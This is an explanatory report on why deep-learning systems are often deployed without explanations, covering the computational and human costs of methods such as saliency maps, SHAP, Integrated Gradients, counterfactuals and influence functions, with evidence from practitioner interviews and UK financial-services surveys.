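# Why deep-learning systems are often deployed without explanations, and how cost decides which explanation methods are used

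## What explanation methods do and what they cost

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that helps people understand why a machine-learning model produces a given output. Much of the field concerns deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the numerical settings of a many-layered neural network until its outputs match a large set of examples. These networks read medical scans, screen payments for fraud and write text. Nobody writes their decision rules by hand, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) broadly defines an explanation as any information that helps a user understand why a model shows a pattern of decisions, or how it arrived at a single one.

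Writers disagree on the difference between "explainability" and "interpretability". In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call a description interpretable if a person can follow it, and a system explainable only if its reasons also stand up to questions and audits. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), other authors use "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons for particular outputs. The rest of this report uses the two words interchangeably.

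### From a scan to a score, and back

In April 2025 the FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared Annalise Enterprise, software that checks chest X-rays for five findings, including a collapsed lung. The software uses a convolutional neural network, a type of network that slides small filters across an image. Its maker trained the network on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies. When the network detects a suspected finding, the software notifies the hospital's worklist system so that a clinician can open the study sooner. The notification applies to the whole study, and the product is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image".

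Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained CheXNet, a 121-layer network, to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. They first shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 positions. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to later layers. The last layer produces one number, z, which the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. One complete run from pixels to p is called a forward pass.

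Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the software flags a scan. For a collapsed lung, the Annalise network at a threshold of 0.300 caught 95.0% of the true cases in its test and correctly left 94.1% of the other scans unflagged. At 0.400, those figures were 90.7% and 96.7%.

The forward pass yields a score without any reason for it. A backward pass runs the other way, from the output to the input, and computes gradients: how much the output would change if one pixel, or one activation, changed slightly. If each layer is a function g, with h₁ = g₁(x), h₂ = g₂(h₁) and so on up to z, the chain rule of calculus gives

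∂z/∂x = (∂z/∂hₙ) × (∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁) × … × (∂h₁/∂x)

and the computer multiplies these factors starting from the output side. A single run therefore gives a gradient for every pixel at once. Training relies on the same procedure, except that it computes gradients for the weights and then adjusts them. A backward pass needs the model's weights and the activations from the forward pass, so a customer who can only send images to a remote service cannot run one. The natural unit for comparing such computations is the forward-equivalent, the work of one forward pass of the model under explanation.

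The owner of a network that flagged a scan can read all of its weights. A list of every parameter and operation would be a complete explanation, as Gilpin and colleagues grant, but it would be too long to be useful. ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ operations on each image. A person who checked one operation per second would need more than 300 years to get through one scan.

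Deep networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but also because the effect of each weight depends on the input. In a simple scorecard, z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the weight w₁ gives the effect of the first feature for every applicant, whatever their other features are. A weight in the fortieth layer of a deep network multiplies an activation that depends on earlier layers and on a large part of the image, and the same weight can raise the score of one scan and lower that of another. The activations also do not correspond neatly to things a radiologist could name. Barez and colleagues describe single neurons that respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

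### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning they analyze a trained model without changing it. The most common is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides up the credit for a prediction. Most feature attribution methods divide the difference f(x) − f(r) among the features, where f is the model's output, x is the actual input and r is a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image, so changing the reference can change the scores.

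On images, attribution scores form a saliency map, and CheXNet's is among the simplest. Its last convolutional layer outputs a set of coarse maps fₖ, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The final layer has a weight wₖ for each map. Rajpurkar and colleagues compute

M = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … 

then enlarge M to the size of the X-ray and lay it on top as a heatmap. Every ingredient is left over from the forward pass, so the heatmap costs next to nothing. It shows where the evidence for pneumonia lay, but not what the network computed from that region or how.

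Other attribution methods run a backward pass, or cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Covering works on almost any model because it requires no access to the weights, but each covered version needs another forward pass. Methods of this sort often fit a simple model to the recorded changes. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), a study of explanation across engineering, law and economics, cautions that this simple model is not guaranteed to match the original. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model computes.

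A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reproduces a standard formula for it: find the alternative input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures how large or costly the change is, and λ sets the balance between the two. For a loan applicant the answer may be a higher income, which is something a person can act on. Scans are harder. Researchers can switch a network's classification by altering pixels imperceptibly, so the smallest change to an X-ray may be invisible noise unless the search considers only realistic images. The search also has to try many candidates; one practitioner whom Evite and colleagues interviewed called it "a very expensive search if it's a big model".

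Influence methods explain a network's output in terms of its training data. For a flagged scan, they return the training X-rays that contributed most to the score, which can expose mislabelled or unrepresentative examples. They do not describe the network's internal computation.

Some models are interpretable by design because they take a form people can follow directly, such as a linear scorecard, a decision tree or a list of rules. But people still need a simplified explanation to follow a tree with thousands of branches. Neural networks can also be made more interpretable by design. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have specified, such as fluid around the lung, and bases its final output on those. Its accuracy falls if the list of concepts omits something that matters.

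Finally, some methods analyze a network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as the patient's sex. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can understand. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and check how the output responds. Barez and colleagues note that this work takes researchers' time and makes iteration slow, in addition to requiring computing.

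Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction. It might explain why the model flagged a scan, or why it gave two similar scans different results. A global explanation covers the whole model, including its purpose, data, general logic and limits, somewhat like a user's manual. Engineers can build a partial global explanation from many local ones. Scope affects cost because an organisation can pay for a global explanation once per version of the model, but may have to pay for a local one with every prediction.

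### Adding up the cost

The expense of explaining a deployed model is the sum of six terms:

total cost = S + (N × c) + E + A + H + R

| Term | What it covers | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| S: set-up | Choosing and building the method, and training any extra model it needs | Once per model and method |
| N × c: computation | Number of explanations times the computing cost of each | With every explanation |
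| E: engineering and upkeep | Integration, log storage, new tests when the model changes | As long as the system runs |
| A: lost accuracy | Extra errors if an easier model replaces a better one | With every prediction, explained or not |
| H: people's time | Reading explanations and checking them | Whenever somebody opens one |
| R: disclosure risk | Exposed trade secrets, users who game the system, legal exposure | Whenever an explanation leaves the organisation |

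*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* lists seven costs of explanation: designing the explanations, lower accuracy, keeping audit logs, loss of trade secrets, conflict with security and other policy aims, less freedom to decide differently later, and slower innovation. Explaining a decision reduces later freedom because whoever gives a reason for it implicitly commits to the same rule in the next case. The list omits the computation each explanation requires and the reader's time, both of which can be large.

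*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) points out that cloud providers mostly charge for machine learning by the amount of computation, so each explanation adds to the bill. The same paper cites interviews and diary studies of media recommendation and search autocompletion, in which people rarely wanted explanations day to day and the effort of understanding one could outweigh its benefit. Those products are low-stakes, and a radiologist may feel differently. But explanations of the same prediction can disagree, and a radiologist would have to spend time deciding which to believe or ignore the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both put the features in the same order).

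"Explanations are expensive" can refer to computing or to clinicians' time, and a rough calculation shows how unequal the two can be. Suppose a group of hospitals processes 1,000 scans a day with a network of ResNet's size, and an attribution method needs 50 forward-equivalents per scan. That adds 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a day, which a graphics processor sustaining 10¹³ operations per second completes in 50 seconds. If clinicians then spend ten seconds on each heatmap, they spend nearly three hours in total. All the figures except ResNet's size are invented, and a much larger model or a more demanding method would shift the balance towards computation.

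An explanation is worth producing when its benefits exceed its total cost. The benefits are that developers or users find errors, people make better decisions, and the organisation meets its duties to regulators or affected people. These benefits grow with the harm a wrong output can do, so a detailed explanation of a serious accident may justify almost any of the costs above, while an explanation of why a streaming service suggested a particular series may justify very little.

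Hardly anyone can express all of this in a single unit. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* scores each item low, medium or high, which seems about as precise as the matter allows. Researchers often don't measure even the parts they could. A review of health applications, *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024), found that most comparisons of explanation methods leave out cost. Organisations evidently do consider it, since the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator reported in 2019 that cost and resources were the main reason they gave for not providing explanations.

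Organisations can avoid explanation methods in three senses. The simplest is that they provide no explanation at all. Annalise Enterprise gives its clinical users none, though cost may not be the reason. Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018) reproduces the regulatory definition of this kind of triage software, which specifies that the device does not mark or highlight a location in the image. A product with a heatmap would fall outside that definition, however little computation the heatmap needed.

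An organisation may also produce explanations and show them only to its engineers. This removes much of the expense because only the cases under investigation need explaining, the readers are specialists, and nothing is disclosed outside the organisation. Developers can still find errors this way, but the patient or loan applicant gets no explanation.

The organisation may also choose a cheaper method over a more informative one. For instance, it may use a heatmap, which needs little computation beyond the forward pass, instead of a counterfactual search or a study of the activations. Outsiders will find this form of avoidance the hardest to notice, because a product with a heatmap counts as explained.

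## How much explanation methods are used in practice

Evidence about the use of explanation methods comes mainly from interviews with practitioners and surveys of firms, which appear to disagree. Interviewers found that explanations rarely reached anyone but the engineers who built the model. Yet in a 2024 survey of British financial firms, four out of five firms using AI reported having an explanation method. The interviews cover a few dozen organisations and describe in detail what some of them did. Hundreds of firms, mostly in finance, answered the surveys, but each had to summarise all its systems in a few answers.

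### Who reads the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. It predates the wide use of large language models, but it examines individual deployments closely.

Fiddler Labs, which employed one of the authors, led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. These data scientists wanted to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and to notice when incoming data had drifted away from the training data. They also wanted reasons to give to customers and evidence for internal audits. They evidently went without explanations they could have used, but the interviewers asked them directly whether explainability would help, which makes it easy to say yes.

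The other thirty or so people came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Roughly a third were executives, half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Such a group probably cares more about explanations than the average company does. Even so, most of the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check a model before deployment. Engineers read the explanations in five of the paper's eight selected examples, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. The borrowers, policyholders and people whose posts the models had judged were not the readers in any of the eight.

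One of the companies, called Organization A in the paper, explains credit models for financial institutions. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Before launch, risk analysts look at explanations of its predictions to check that it relies on the features a person would use. Loan officers can consult the explanations later, and customer-support staff can use them to answer questions about a decision. Each explanation gives the percentage that each feature contributed to the decision, such as 55% for age. Borrowers do not see the explanations, although the company hopes they eventually will.

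Organisations hold explanations back partly because their own experts disagree with the explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that companies generally treat an expert's judgement as correct and compare the explanation with it. When the two differ, the model may have learned a spurious correlation, or the explanation may misrepresent the model. An engineer can investigate which it is, but someone affected by the model's output, such as a borrower, can't. At Organization B, which reads drivers' facial expressions from video, a heatmap showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth instead, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could learn something about their training data from the heatmap, but a driver would have learned very little from it.

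Three organisations also raised concerns about privacy, since an outsider can sometimes use explanations to reconstruct parts of the model or its training data. Some teams had no clear purpose for explanations. One research scientist recalled that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it became a formality.

### Which methods organisations deploy

Feature attribution was by far the most common method Bhatt and colleagues encountered, accounting for six of their eight examples. The attribution scores were most often Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features could be added. The organisations approximated these values because the computation needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of features.

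People who work with language software have similar preferences. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in nine countries between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. Seven used LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, and six used gradient-based methods. The researchers wrote to 94 experts and considered only people with experience of explainability or interpretability, so the results indicate which methods specialists choose, but not how many teams use any method at all. The paper counts ten interviewees from industry in one place and nine in another, perhaps because one of the ten works in a research laboratory at a start-up.

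None of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees reported deploying a global explanation method, though some had studied them in research. Organization B's experience suggests one reason. Its engineers could inspect the heatmaps for a single video, but they wanted to know what false alarms had in common across 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps did not help, since the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. The company considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to inspect and label each group. Averaging is easier with tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row, and Organization A planned to average its Shapley values for this purpose.

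Counterfactual explanations interested many organisations because customers can understand them easily. Organization C used them for applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, to flag errors and tell applicants how to correct them. It started with a published search procedure based on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate answers, but had to replace it with something faster. Some of the suggested changes were also impossible in practice, so the company used its training data to guide the search and let experts rule out unrealistic changes by hand. In the paper's list of examples, the readers of these explanations are again engineers.

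The gap between what organisations wanted and what they deployed was widest for influence functions. An influence function estimates how the model's error on one case would change if a particular training example counted for slightly more. More than half of the organisations favoured this technique, but only one had deployed it.

Organization F tried to use influence functions in car insurance to show customers how the company had priced premiums for similar drivers in the past. Influence functions identify the past drivers who most affected the model's prediction for a given customer. The calculation involves second derivatives of the model's error with respect to its weights, and it took too long to give customers an answer. When the organization let it run anyway, many of the most influential drivers turned out to be outliers with highly unusual records, and they were influential for every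 customer. A customer who asked about similar drivers would therefore have received a list of people unlike them.

A faster computer would have removed the delay, but the results still would not have shown the similarity the customer had asked about. The technique correctly identifies training records that influenced a prediction, but an extreme record can shift a model's predictions for people it has little in common with. Organization F's case is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of computing time than it first appears. The outliers might still have been useful to an engineer cleaning the training data.

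### What practitioners find lacking

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, and only four considered their explanation methods sufficient for their goals. The other 11 did not, even though they had specialised in explainability and could presumably choose among the available tools. Seven of the 15 had worked on projects in which explainability was a main requirement, including projects in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. For five it was an additional feature, and for three it was neither.

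The interviewees said that explanations need processing power and memory, and add delays that can make a live system hard to use. They also considered their usual methods infeasible for the largest language models. Bhatt and colleagues had heard similar complaints about delay several years earlier, when the models were much smaller.

Models that are interpretable by design avoid most of that computation, but Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that such models often perform worse. Many found this trade-off less troublesome for low-stakes products, where they can choose performance, but in medicine and law they need both performance and interpretability. They also described other obstacles. Some explanation software is no longer maintained, and an engineer without medical training may not be able to tell whether an explanation of a medical text makes sense. The paper uses terms such as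 "some" and "many" experts rather than exact counts, so it doesn't show whether computation matters more than the other obstacles.

Practitioners also have trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees had no agreed benchmarks, and human-written explanations to compare against are often unavailable or expensive to collect. In Bhatt and colleagues' eight examples, organisations compared methods by mathematical criteria such as completeness (whether the scores add up to the difference f(x) − f(r)) and sensitivity (how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly). None of the eight includes how long an explanation took or whether it helped a reader make better decisions. The review of health applications in the previous section found the same gap in research comparisons. Most mentions of cost in this literature are therefore complaints,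 without a figure in seconds or money.

### Why financial firms report high use

The UK's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported much higher figures in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). They received answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 70 firms, used some kind of explanation method. Feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most popular, and more than half of firms used three or more methods.

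These firms were responding to a survey by their own regulators. Financial firms also have legal and supervisory reasons to explain or validate their models, so many would need a method whatever it cost. Some of the data scientists in the 2020 interviews worked at financial organisations where every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment. A similar survey of shops or software companies might produce a much lower figure.

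The 81% is also a share of firms rather than of models. The median large UK bank reported 39 uses of AI, and the median large international bank reported 49. A bank that explained only one credit model would presumably count the same as a bank that explained all of its models.

Many of these models are not deep networks. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, made up 32% of all reported uses. Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, were second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. Software for tree-based models can usually rank the features during training with almost no extra computation. Bhatt and colleagues also noticed that many organisations still used older techniques such as logistic regression, probably because they needed simpler models. One research scientist told them that general-purpose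 explanation methods were "likely overkill" for some of these models.

The comparison is even harder because the two sources use "feature importance" differently. The Bank of England uses it for a general ranking of a model's features, which is a global explanation, while Bhatt and colleagues use it for scores that explain a single prediction. So the 72% of firms that reported feature importance may include many that have never explained an individual decision, and the 2020 interviews may have found no global methods partly because of what the researchers counted as global.

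The survey's results also don't distinguish explanations for customers from explanations for staff. A bank could calculate SHAP scores for a tree-based credit model, show them only to its risk analysts and truthfully report that it uses an explanation method. Its customers and anyone affected by its neural networks would still receive no explanation. Organization A's clients in the 2020 study come close to this. The high figure in finance is therefore compatible with the interviews, though it doesn't prove that most banks work this way.

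At least half of the firms with an explanation method did not claim to understand their AI fully. Roughly 70 firms had a method, but among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% (about 34 firms) claimed a complete understanding of the AI technologies they used. Another 46% claimed only a partial understanding, which the regulators attributed largely to models bought from other companies. In a separate question about obstacles to adopting AI, 16% of firms called transparency and explainability a large constraint, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one.

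### Generative AI and the shift towards testing

The regulators have since repeated the survey, taking responses until 31 July and publishing the results on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with little AI to report may have been less likely to respond. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 196 respondents, 86% of which used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 advises care in comparing the results with those from 2024, because both the respondents and the questions changed.

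The mix of systems appears to have changed a great deal. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs, made up 17% of reported uses. The two categories are not identical, and ten respondents accounted for 43% of all systems in 2026, so the change partly reflects what a few big firms are doing. A feature ranking from a tree-based model does not help explain a paragraph written by a language model, so the 81% from 2024 may be a poor guide to current practice. Neither Legal 500 nor Lewis Silkin gives a newer figure for the use of explanation methods.

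Firms also buy more of their AI from outside. Third-party systems made up 39% of the total in 2026, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the greatest potential impact. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for systems from third parties. For highly material third-party systems, as Legal 500 notes, 81% relied on contracts and on the vendor's assurances. (The match with the 2024 figure for explanation methods is a coincidence.)

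A firm that can use a model only through a remote service is limited to explanation methods such as changing the input and observing the output, and it pays for each extra call. Many firms are in this position. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. Among the financial firms, 63% used internal workflows built on outside foundation models, and 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI of all kinds. A method that needs hundreds of paid calls for each explanation would quickly use up a budget of that size.

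Regulators worry about the resulting opacity. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of them placed opaque models and a lack of explainability among the top risks of AI in finance. The firms most often named data privacy (74%) and unreliable outputs (70%). IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In that survey, 63% were willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, and SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it has an interest in showing that banks need better controls. The answers still suggest that many banks place a limited value on explanations, even apart from the cost of computing them.

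Some firms are moving away from the idea that they need to explain a model's workings at all. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three private discussions that the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants argued that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

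A working group of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum for regulators and industry, has defined explainability along the same lines. Its definition centres on understanding decisions and whether a system behaves as intended (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The group's case study relied on human oversight, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and records of decisions that an auditor can check. These measures can catch serious faults and work on models whose weights the firm cannot see, but they do not explain why the system produced a particular output. Firms that adopt this definition could report that a system is explainable without using any of the methods that the 2024 survey counted.

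The FCA has made a similar concession about customers. In October 2026 it published examples of good and bad practice from its work with firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, but says customers should know when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA also criticised firms for giving customers technical explanations they could not understand. A firm can write most of the information the FCA asks for once and give it to every customer, without computing anything for individual decisions. A customer refused a loan would learn that a model was involved and how to complain, but not necessarily why the model gave the application its score.

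## The computation needed to explain one prediction

A computer can take from milliseconds to months to explain why a model gave one scan or loan application its score, depending on the method. If a hospital's image classifier takes 10 milliseconds per forward pass and handles one image at a time, an explanation that needs as much computation as 100 forward passes will keep the radiologist waiting for one second. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many versions of the input the method runs through the model and whether each one also needs a backward pass.

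### Methods that use gradients

The simplest attribution method scores each pixel by its gradient, often multiplied by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Calculating an input gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. In the backward pass, the computer multiplies the gradient by the same table with rows and columns swapped, which takes about as many operations. An input gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes. In training, the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as it does for an input gradient, because the computer also calculates a gradient for every weight.

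A backward pass also needs extra memory because it uses the activations computed for the particular scan. If a layer replaces negative values with zero, its derivative is 1 where the value was positive and 0 where it was negative. Transformers also multiply activations by each other, and the derivative with respect to one factor is the value of the other. Software that only makes predictions can discard a layer's activations once the next layers have used them, but software that runs a backward pass must keep them or compute them again.

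An early layer of an image classifier with 64 maps of 112 by 112 values produces about 800,000 activations, or 3.2 megabytes at four bytes each. A deep classifier has dozens of layers, but storing their activations for one X-ray is still manageable. Language models need far more memory. A model might have 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). For a document of 10,000 tokens, storing just one set of activations per layer would take 13 gigabytes at two bytes each.

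Grad-CAM avoids most of the backward pass. CheXNet's heatmap multiplies each of the last convolutional maps fₖ by a weight from the final layer, which works only if the network ends in a particular way. Grad-CAM uses gradients instead, so it also works on other convolutional networks:

αₖ = average of ∂z/∂fₖ over all positions in map k

M = max(0, α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …)

Here z is the score of the class to be explained. The backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so the total computation is usually only a little more than that of one forward pass. Sarpong and Commey more cautiously count a full forward and backward pass.

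The resulting heatmap is coarse and may depend little on the class being explained. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared heatmaps for a model's first and second guesses about the same photograph. On three of four networks, they could not show with their test that Grad-CAM's two heatmaps typically shared less than half of their most important pixels. To address this, they also compute gradients for three classes that the model often confuses with the first, and remove from the original gradient what it shares with these. This takes four short backward passes instead of one.

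Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs from output to input as well, but it divides up the output score instead of computing a derivative. If neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, each neuron i in the layer below receives a share proportional to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to neuron j. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, put the running time at about three forward passes. The method needs access to every layer, and different types of layer call for different versions of the rule.

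All of these methods examine the model at a single input, which can mislead. Suppose a score rises as a region of the image gets brighter, but levels off at half brightness. If the region is brighter than that, its gradient is zero, even though its brightness raised the score. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed a classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

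Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input r to the actual input x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

For the bright region, the early part of the path covers the range where brightness still affected the output. The computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at K points along the path, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(r) if the approximation is close enough. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, so an explanation takes 2K forward-equivalents, or 100 for 50 points.

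SmoothGrad reduces noise by adding small random changes to the input and averaging the gradients of N such copies:

R = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂x

This method takes as much computation as 2N forward passes. Combining the two ideas multiplies the number of gradients needed. Samek and colleagues took five steps along each of five paths, so they needed 25 gradients per image. Expected Gradients repeats the path calculation for M reference inputs, so it needs K × M gradients when each path has K points. According to Sarpong and Commey, a related method that scores pairs of features needs a number of gradients proportional to K², which is 2,500 when K is 50.

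### Methods that alter the input

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the score falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i hidden)

Occlusion needs one forward pass for the original input and one for each hidden part, so finer detail takes more computation. Samek and colleagues hid patches of 32 by 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, that gives 13 positions in each direction, or 169. Steps of 8 pixels would give 625 positions, and steps of one pixel would give more than 37,000.

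The same researchers timed three methods on a graphics processor. For the classifier VGG-16, occlusion produced 2.4 explanations per second, their 25-gradient version of Integrated Gradients produced 5.8, and LRP produced 204. The methods ranked in the same order on a second network, ResNet-50.

Random masking, as in the method RISE, hides many parts at once. It runs N randomly masked copies through the model and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel was visible. This costs N forward-equivalents. LIME also uses random copies, but fits a simple linear model to the results by minimising

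Σₖ πₖ × [f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − (v₀ + v₁s₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + v₂s₂⁽ᵏ⁾ + …)]²

where sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 if part i is visible in copy k and 0 if it is hidden, and πₖ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are the explanation. With 1,000 copies, LIME costs 1,000 forward-equivalents plus a regression, which is usually cheap by comparison.

Shapley values take more computation than occlusion because they account for combinations of features. Suppose a model gives a scan a score of 0.9 when regions A and B are both visible, 0.3 when only A is, 0.2 when only B is, and 0.1 when neither is. Hiding A lowers the score by 0.7, and hiding B lowers it by 0.6. Occlusion therefore assigns the two regions a total of 1.3 points of credit, although together they raise the score by only 0.8.

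Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the regions could appear. If A comes first, it adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.6. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. A's Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.45, and B's is 0.35. The two add up to 0.8. For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are visible. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

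Each feature can be visible or hidden, so d features give 2ᵈ possible sets, and the exact calculation needs the model's output for every set. For 30 image regions, that is about 1.07 billion outputs. This count assumes that the program saves each output for reuse. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that without reuse, the number of model runs rises to d × 2ᵈ, which is 30 times as many for 30 regions.

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights each set by

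(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. These weights favour sets in which almost everything is hidden or almost everything is visible. With every set included, the regression would give the exact Shapley values. Hidden features also need some substitute value, and users commonly take it from several real examples in turn and average the outputs. The cost is then the number of sampled sets times the number of reference examples.

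Published formulas for the amount of computation Kernel SHAP needs differ. Sarpong and Commey multiply the number of samples by the number of features, while in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) the computation grows with the square of the number of features. In practice, users choose how many sets of features to sample, and sampling fewer makes the estimates noisier. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used 200 sets to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected language models. This took 57,000 calls per model for 285 questions, and about 1.4 million calls in the whole project. The 200 sets were enough to identify the adjectives with the largest effects, but the estimates for those in the middle were noisier.

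### Counterfactuals and influential training examples

A counterfactual search minimises the total introduced earlier, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). With access to gradients, a program can start from x and repeatedly adjust x′ in the direction that lowers this total:

x′ ← x′ − η × (gradient of the total with respect to x′)

where η sets the size of each step. Every step costs about two forward-equivalents. If the output has not reached y′ at the end, the program raises λ and tries again. A search with 500 steps at each of five values of λ costs 5,000 forward-equivalents. Without gradients, the program has to test candidates instead, and 100 candidates over 50 rounds of a genetic algorithm also cost 5,000. Nobody can be sure of the number of steps in advance, and the search may end without an acceptable answer.

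Influence functions calculate the effect of a training example z on the model's error in one case as follows:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to all the weights. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term describes how z pushes on the weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and its inverse converts that push into the distance the weights would move. The first term converts that movement into a change in error on the case being explained.

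H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 5 × 10⁷ weights, like ResNet, it contains 2.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers and would fill 10 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods would take about 10²³ operations, or 400 years at 10¹³ operations per second. Programs therefore find H⁻¹∇L(test) without constructing H, by solving a system of linear equations in steps that each multiply H by a vector. Each product takes only a few forward-equivalents per training example, but H is an average over all the training data, so the program must go through the data repeatedly or use only a sample.

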